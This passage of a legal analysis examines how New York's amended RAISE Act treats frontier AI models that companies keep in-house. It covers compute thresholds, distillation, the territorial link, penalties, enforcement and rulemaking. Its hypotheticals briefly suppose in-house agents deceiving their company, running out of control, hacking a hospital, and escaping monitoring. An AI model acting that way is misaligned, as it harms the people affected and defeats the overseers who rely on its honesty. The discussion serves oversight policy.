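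In the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, the amended text also specifies that the total number of operations includes those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The original text had no such rule, and its definition of cost referred only to the "final training run". A developer could have argued that later training was separate, or even that only the cost of a short final round of fine-tuning counted.

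Counting later training makes sense because it can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index. Anthropic attributes such gains to reinforcement learning.

The rule is particularly useful for in-house variants. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, releases it and then continues training a copy for its researchers. Once the copy has had another 2 × 10^25 operations, any further training makes it a frontier model, even though the public version isn't one. If the original is above the threshold, so is every version derived from its weights, including a version without safety filters that took only an afternoon of fine-tuning.

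A bank doesn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's frontier model, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". To qualify, the bank would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself.

The Act's coverage of versions saved partway through a training run is less certain. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and lets its staff use a version saved a quarter of the way through. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading this version doesn't count yet. The attorney general could reply that a frontier developer includes someone who has "initiated the training of a frontier model", which implies that an unfinished model can already be a frontier model. That argument has some force, but the phrase could also describe what the model will become.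 A cautious company would cover the early version in its framework.

The biggest loss is the clause on distillation. Under the original text, a smaller model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million. The amended text has no equivalent, and the operations used to train the larger model count towards the smaller one's total only if the smaller one starts from the larger one's weights. A company could therefore distil its best model into a smaller one, run thousands of copies as research agents and leave the smaller model out of its framework. If the copies got out of control and injured somebody, the company wouldn't have to report the incident unless a frontier model was also involved.

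The table applies both definitions to six models that a company keeps in-house.

| In-house model | Frontier model under the original text? | Frontier model under the amended text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | Yes | Yes |
| The same number of operations on newer chips, costing $80 million | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, then 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Unclear | Yes |
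| A version of the $150 million model without safety filters, after brief fine-tuning | Probably, as the same model | Yes |
| A small model distilled from the $150 million model for $8 million | Yes | No, unless it starts from the larger model's weights |
| A highly capable model that took 6 × 10^25 operations in all | No | No |

### Powerful models below the line

The last row of the table may describe some of the best models in use. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage that backslashN quotes. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to what New York's definition measures. The two may still differ if Anthropic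 counted only the new training for a model built on an earlier one, because the Act counts the earlier training as well.

Anthropic hasn't published a list of which of its models are above the line. In the comments on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 are below it, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. If that's right, Anthropic is a large frontier developer because of its biggest models, but its duties on internal use and incidents don't cover the Opus models below the line. The original text wouldn't have covered them either, except perhaps through distillation. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos, which could have made it a frontier model under the original text.

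Kaplan's statement concerns released models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心, Anthropic's charts also show three in-house models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Rules on internal use matter most for these in-house models, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether New York's definition covers them.

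A company's most capable model may not be the one that took the most computing to train, because better methods can make up for less computing. Nesov roughly calculates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the improvements of 2026 make training about three times as efficient, a company could now match it with about 10^26 operations, which is the Act's threshold. Another improvement would take such a model below the threshold. Nesov thinks that even the strongest in-house model on the charts may owe its abilities to better methods rather than a bigger training run.

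A fixed threshold still lets a company work out before training whether the Act will apply, and the company can't influence the answer by choosing easy tests. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development combines evaluations of what a model can do, its ability to escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Those measures would suit internal use much better than a count of operations, but officials would have to rely on the developer's tests or pay for their own. The best rule would probably cover any model above 10^26 operations and any smaller model that performs as well as one above that threshold.

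California may revisit the threshold first. According to Gluck's chart, SB 53 lets the state's Department of Technology recommend new definitions of the regulated models and developers. A change there wouldn't carry over to New York, because New York copied California's threshold into its own statute. SB 53 also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, a provision New York left out.

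### The connection to New York

Both texts cover a frontier model only if its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York State, "in whole or in part". A public chatbot meets this condition as soon as people in New York can use it, but a model that only a company's staff use may not meet it.

The condition applies to each model separately. A company can have a million customers in New York and still argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model that its researchers built and use in San Francisco. Using the unreleased model to help build the one the customers use makes no difference.

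The Act's scope provision has the same wording in both texts, but the new meaning of "deploy" changes what it covers. An employee in Manhattan who uses an in-house model to write product code no longer counts as deploying it in New York, so the state has to show that the model was developed partly in New York or was operating there.

Running a model on servers in New York should be a sufficient link to the state, because the model is operating there wherever its users are. Having staff in New York who work on the training code or training data should also be sufficient, since they develop the model "in part". The Act sets no minimum, so on a literal reading even one engineer working from home in Albany would count. A sales office wouldn't count by itself, because its staff don't develop the model. Large developers must list their New York offices in the disclosure statement they file, so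 the state would know where to start asking questions.

The Act's reach is less clear when an employee in New York uses a model on servers in another state. The company could argue that a model operates where its chips are. But the words "in part" suggest a broader reading, and someone who instructs the model and receives its work in New York is, in the ordinary sense, operating it from there. The state has the better argument if the use is regular. A similar question would arise if an agent running in California broke into a hospital's computers in Buffalo and ran commands on them. It would be odd if a safety law treated that agent as operating only in California, though a court might distinguish between where a model operates and where it has effects.

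The condition may exclude few of the largest developers' in-house models. Google, Meta and Microsoft have had AI research groups in New York City for years, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. If researchers in those offices can use the company's in-house models, the state has a good case that the condition is met. But a company could keep a particular model out of the Act by limiting it to staff and servers outside New York, and a secret project with a small team may be limited in this way without any intent to avoid the Act. Safe Superintelligence has its offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes. Unless it also uses servers or has remote staff in New York, even the duty to report incidents might not apply to it.

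The condition probably helps New York answer a claim that it is regulating business in other states. California's SB 53 has no such limit, as Gluck points out, so a model that stays in a Californian office is still subject to its rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, lists Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind. The gap therefore mostly affects what New York's own officials learn.

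### Universities and Empire AI

The original text exempted accredited colleges and universities anywhere, to the extent that they did academic research. The amended text exempts only those in New York State, and only for academic research on AI models. A private university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model partly on servers in New York would no longer be exempt. Many large universities have revenue above $500 million, but few could afford to train such a model, so the change is unlikely to matter soon.

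The amended text also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's universities and research institutions. If the consortium itself trained a frontier model, it would not have to give the state a framework, summary or incident report, even if it used the model for something other than academic research.

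## Who enforces the internal-use duties and what the state can add

New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that violates a duty covering its internal use of models. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the attorney general's express power to ask a court to stop the conduct. Under the amendments, the attorney general still brings the lawsuits, but the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives the filings and can write rules.

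### Penalties

| | Original text | Amended text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| Later violations | Up to $30 million | Up to $3 million each |
| What draws these penalties | Any violation of section 1421, which contained all the duties | Four listed failures |
| Who can face them | Large developers | Large frontier developers |
| Court orders | Injunctive or declaratory relief | Not mentioned |
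| Fines imposed by an agency | None | $1,000 a day for registration failures |
| Private lawsuits | No right to sue | No right to sue |

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Under the original text (the New York State Senate's copy of the bill as passed), a court could have ordered a company to stop its own staff from using a dangerous model. Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires. It would have suited a dispute over whether using one model to build another counted as deployment, because the attorney general could have got an answer without seeking a penalty.

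Section 1427 of the amended text, in the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, lists the four failures that draw a penalty. For in-house models, they could look like this:

- **A missing or non-compliant document.** The company assesses the risk from internal use but sends the Office no summary, or publishes a framework that leaves internal use out.
- **An unreported incident.** An in-house agent deceives the company in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and the company doesn't tell the Office within 72 hours.
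- **A breach of the company's own framework.** Staff start using a model before the review that the framework promises.
- **A misleading statement.** The company tells the Office that it monitors all its in-house agents when it monitors half of them.

The list omits the duty to keep redacted information for five years. A company that deleted the unredacted version of its pages on monitoring staff within that period would break the Act, but section 1427 sets no penalty for doing so.

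The section also doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose a company skips four quarterly summaries. If each one is a separate violation, the maximum is $1 million plus three times $3 million, or $10 million. The company could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only after a court has found an earlier one, which would reduce the maximum to $4 million. Breaches of a framework are even harder to count. If engineers copy an unreleased model's weights 30 times without the second approval that the framework requires, the maximum could be $88 million for 30 violations or $1 million for one continuing lapse.

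The $1 million penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which is over $500 million. A company that expected a month of in-house use to put it ahead of a rival could treat the penalty as a business expense. Bad publicity might deter it more, but only if someone discovered the violation.

### Whether a court can still stop in-house use

Under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, an older statute, New York's attorney general can probably seek a court order against a company that keeps breaking the RAISE Act. The section applies to any person who engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or persistent illegality in business, according to the wording quoted on the legal site Leagle. Repeated RAISE Act violations are illegal acts, and they would occur in the course of the company's business, which is training and running models.

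The company would point out that the legislature removed an injunction clause from the original text. It could add that other laws refer to section 63(12) explicitly. One article of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's copy, provides that repeated violations count as persistent illegality under that section, and the RAISE Act has no such clause. But section 63(12) covers illegal acts in general, so it applies even if a statute doesn't mention it. Section 1424 of the amended text also preserves "rights or remedies under existing law". The attorney general has the better argument, though no court has considered it.

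One missed summary wouldn't be enough. In *State v. Mohawk Arms Inc* (1975), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, refused an injunction under section 63(12) because the attorney general had relied on a single transaction. A company that skips several summaries, or uses a model for months without the safeguards in its framework, is much closer to what the section describes.

An injunction would also do less than under the original text, because the amended text makes less conduct illegal. A court could order a company to stop using a model until it had carried out a review that its framework promised, but not merely because the model was too dangerous to use, since the amendments removed that ban.

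Section 63(12) matters most for smaller frontier developers, because the Act's penalty clause doesn't cover them. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Act has no enforcement provision for their misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act also has none for their failures to report incidents. Section 63(12) applies to "any person", so if a research company with no revenue repeatedly concealed incidents involving its in-house model, the attorney general could still ask a court to make it report them.

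The attorney general can also issue subpoenas under section 63(12) before deciding whether to sue. This power could be more useful than the injunction, because the amended text gives officials no right to see a company's full framework or its internal-use assessments.

### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 requires a large frontier developer to have a current statement on file to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, so it covers in-house work. It is the only part of the amended text that makes a filing a condition of working on a model.

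The required information covers the company and its owners. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so it usually lists a parent company or no one.

None of these items concerns a model, but the Office could add a question about how many frontier models the company has in-house and what its staff use them for. Section 1428(2) requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Polk also reads the section as allowing the state to require additional information. A company must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the reported information changes materially, so it would have to file a new statement if its answer about in-house models changed materially.

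A company could object that the statutory list covers only identity and ownership, and that "all the information" means more detail of the same kind. It would also worry about confidentiality, because the Act's public-records exemption doesn't cover disclosure statements. The Office would have to rely on general exemptions to keep an unreleased model out of the public file.

The daily fine provision contains a drafting error. The fine applies to a person who works on "a large frontier model" partly in New York, but the Act defines large frontier developers, not large frontier models. Public.Law's copy of the codified section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, still has the phrase. A court would very probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because the fine would otherwise have no clear meaning.

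After notice and a hearing, the Office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on a company that fails to file its statement or leaves false information uncorrected. The attorney general could probably seek the larger penalties too, since the statement is a document that the Act requires the company to transmit. Because section 1428 forbids unregistered work, a company that kept working without filing would also be a strong candidate for an injunction. A New York court might therefore be able to halt a company's in-house work for failure to file, but not for creating an unreasonable risk of mass deaths.

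### What the Office could require by rule

Under Section 1429, the Office may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act and "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. DWT contrasts this with California's law, which gives the responsible agency no broad power to make rules.

A developer would have a weak argument that the words "may consider" let the Office think about new requirements but not impose them. An agency doesn't need statutory authority just to consider requirements, and the section is headed "Rulemaking authority". A better objection is that New York courts strike down rules in which an agency makes new policy instead of filling in the details of a statute. The table applies that distinction to some rules on internal use.

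| Possible rule | Could the Office adopt it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define "internal use" to include safety tests and use by affiliates | Probably | The Act uses the term without defining it |
| Define "extensively" to include a few researchers who leave agents running unattended | Probably | The word is vague, though a rule that covered all use would erase it |
| Require each summary to identify the models, their safeguards and any past misbehaviour | Probably | It gives content to an existing duty |
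| Require a short filing when a company has made no assessment | Probably | It is a reporting requirement |
| Require reports of weight thefts that injured nobody | Arguably | It is also a reporting requirement, but the legislature chose the injury condition |
| Require an assessment before each new in-house model | Doubtful | It is a duty to assess, not to report |
| Ban unreasonably risky internal use | No | The legislature removed this ban |

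The rule on weight thefts has two further problems. First, the penalty for unreported incidents applies only to those that section 1422 requires a company to report, so for an unreported theft the attorney general would have to rely on the penalty for missing documents. Second, the public-records exemption for incident reports covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft that hurt nobody isn't one. The Office could avoid both problems by requiring companies to describe such thefts in their internal-use summaries. There is already a penalty for missing summaries, and the summaries are probably exempt from disclosure.

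Defining "internal use" should come first, because the summaries, the incident form and the framework all depend on it. Without a definition, two companies could use a model in the same way and only one might report it.

Davis Polk notes that the Office must give notice of proposed rules and take comments. A rule proposed in December 2026 would therefore be unlikely to take effect before the Act does. The November press reports on the state's preparations describe registration and enforcement but mention no proposed rule, so developers may have to write their first summaries with only the statute as guidance.

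### Preparations up to December 2026

The Office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Spangler reports that the Office's deputy director is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company.

On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, which will lead enforcement of the Act. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run the unit, and the office had begun hiring for it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists the unit's other work, including chatbots that fail to respond to suicidal users, chatbot features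 that could harm children, and AI-generated intimate images. Breaches involving in-house models usually lack the identifiable victims who can complain in those cases, so the unit could easily spend most of its time on other work.

The unit will also depend on the Office for information. The Office decides whether to pass on the incident reports and internal-use summaries it receives, but it can't fine a company for a missing or misleading one. The Act allows the two agencies to solve this with a standing agreement to share every summary.

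Employees are the other likely source of cases. In September, James's office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. An engineer who sees colleagues skip a review the developer promised in its framework could report it there. The RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law.

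Governor Hochul has also announced a research centre that will run "independent" tests of frontier systems, do scientific research and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 10 November). Its staff could help the Office judge whether a framework or a summary makes technical sense. But the Act doesn't give the Office or a research centre any right to test models, so the centre would need a company's permission to examine a model kept in-house.

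The Act lets the Office share the confidential summaries with other governmental entities, so whether such a centre could read them may depend on who runs it. A centre at a public university would have a good claim to be a governmental entity, but one at a private university would not. One public example is the Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which SUNY, the state university system, describes at Binghamton University.

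### Proposals to go further

The safeguards that Hochul has raised, such as a "kill switch", would probably need legislation, because section 1429 is about reporting and publication. The most detailed proposal is the RAISE Act 2.0. As StateScoop describes it, the bill would change several of the rules that matter for in-house models, besides those on incident reports:

- It would cover companies that have spent over $1 billion on developing frontier models in three years, which could include one with no products or revenue.
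- Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up the development of later ones.
- Independent examiners, licensed by the state, would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments.
- The Office could limit the computing power that a developer uses for training and automated research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
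- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

The court orders would restore some of what the amendments removed, and the limits on computing would go well beyond the original text. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, considers the examiners one of the most important parts. He notes that the outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had only a few days and limited access to company information. For in-house models, the examiners would probably add more than the computing limits would, because the Office can't sensibly decide when to limit a company's research if it relies on the company's own account of the risk.

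New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

### The federal threat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the original text. An executive order can't ban states from enforcing their AI laws, though StateScoop describes this one as doing so. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy, and DWT warned that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets. Spangler's September report discusses the task force without mentioning a suit against the RAISE Act, and New York has continued to prepare for January.

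Unless a federal statute displaces the Act, the task force would need a constitutional argument, for example that New York burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak. The speech argument is probably weaker against the internal-use summaries than against published frameworks, because the summaries are confidential filings with a regulator. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the severability clause would preserve the duty to send summaries, though companies might then make fewer assessments to summarise.

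Congress could override the duties more completely. DWT reports that the president, in a later policy framework, asked Congress to preempt state laws that regulate "AI development". Such a law could remove New York's duties on in-house models while leaving some rules on finished products in place.

The FRONTIER Act came closest to doing this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The July version would have displaced state laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors' summary named the RAISE Act among them. Those subjects would have included the frameworks and incident reports, and probably the internal-use summaries.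 Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reported on 4 December that none of the three main proposals in Congress, including the revised version, would override stronger state laws.
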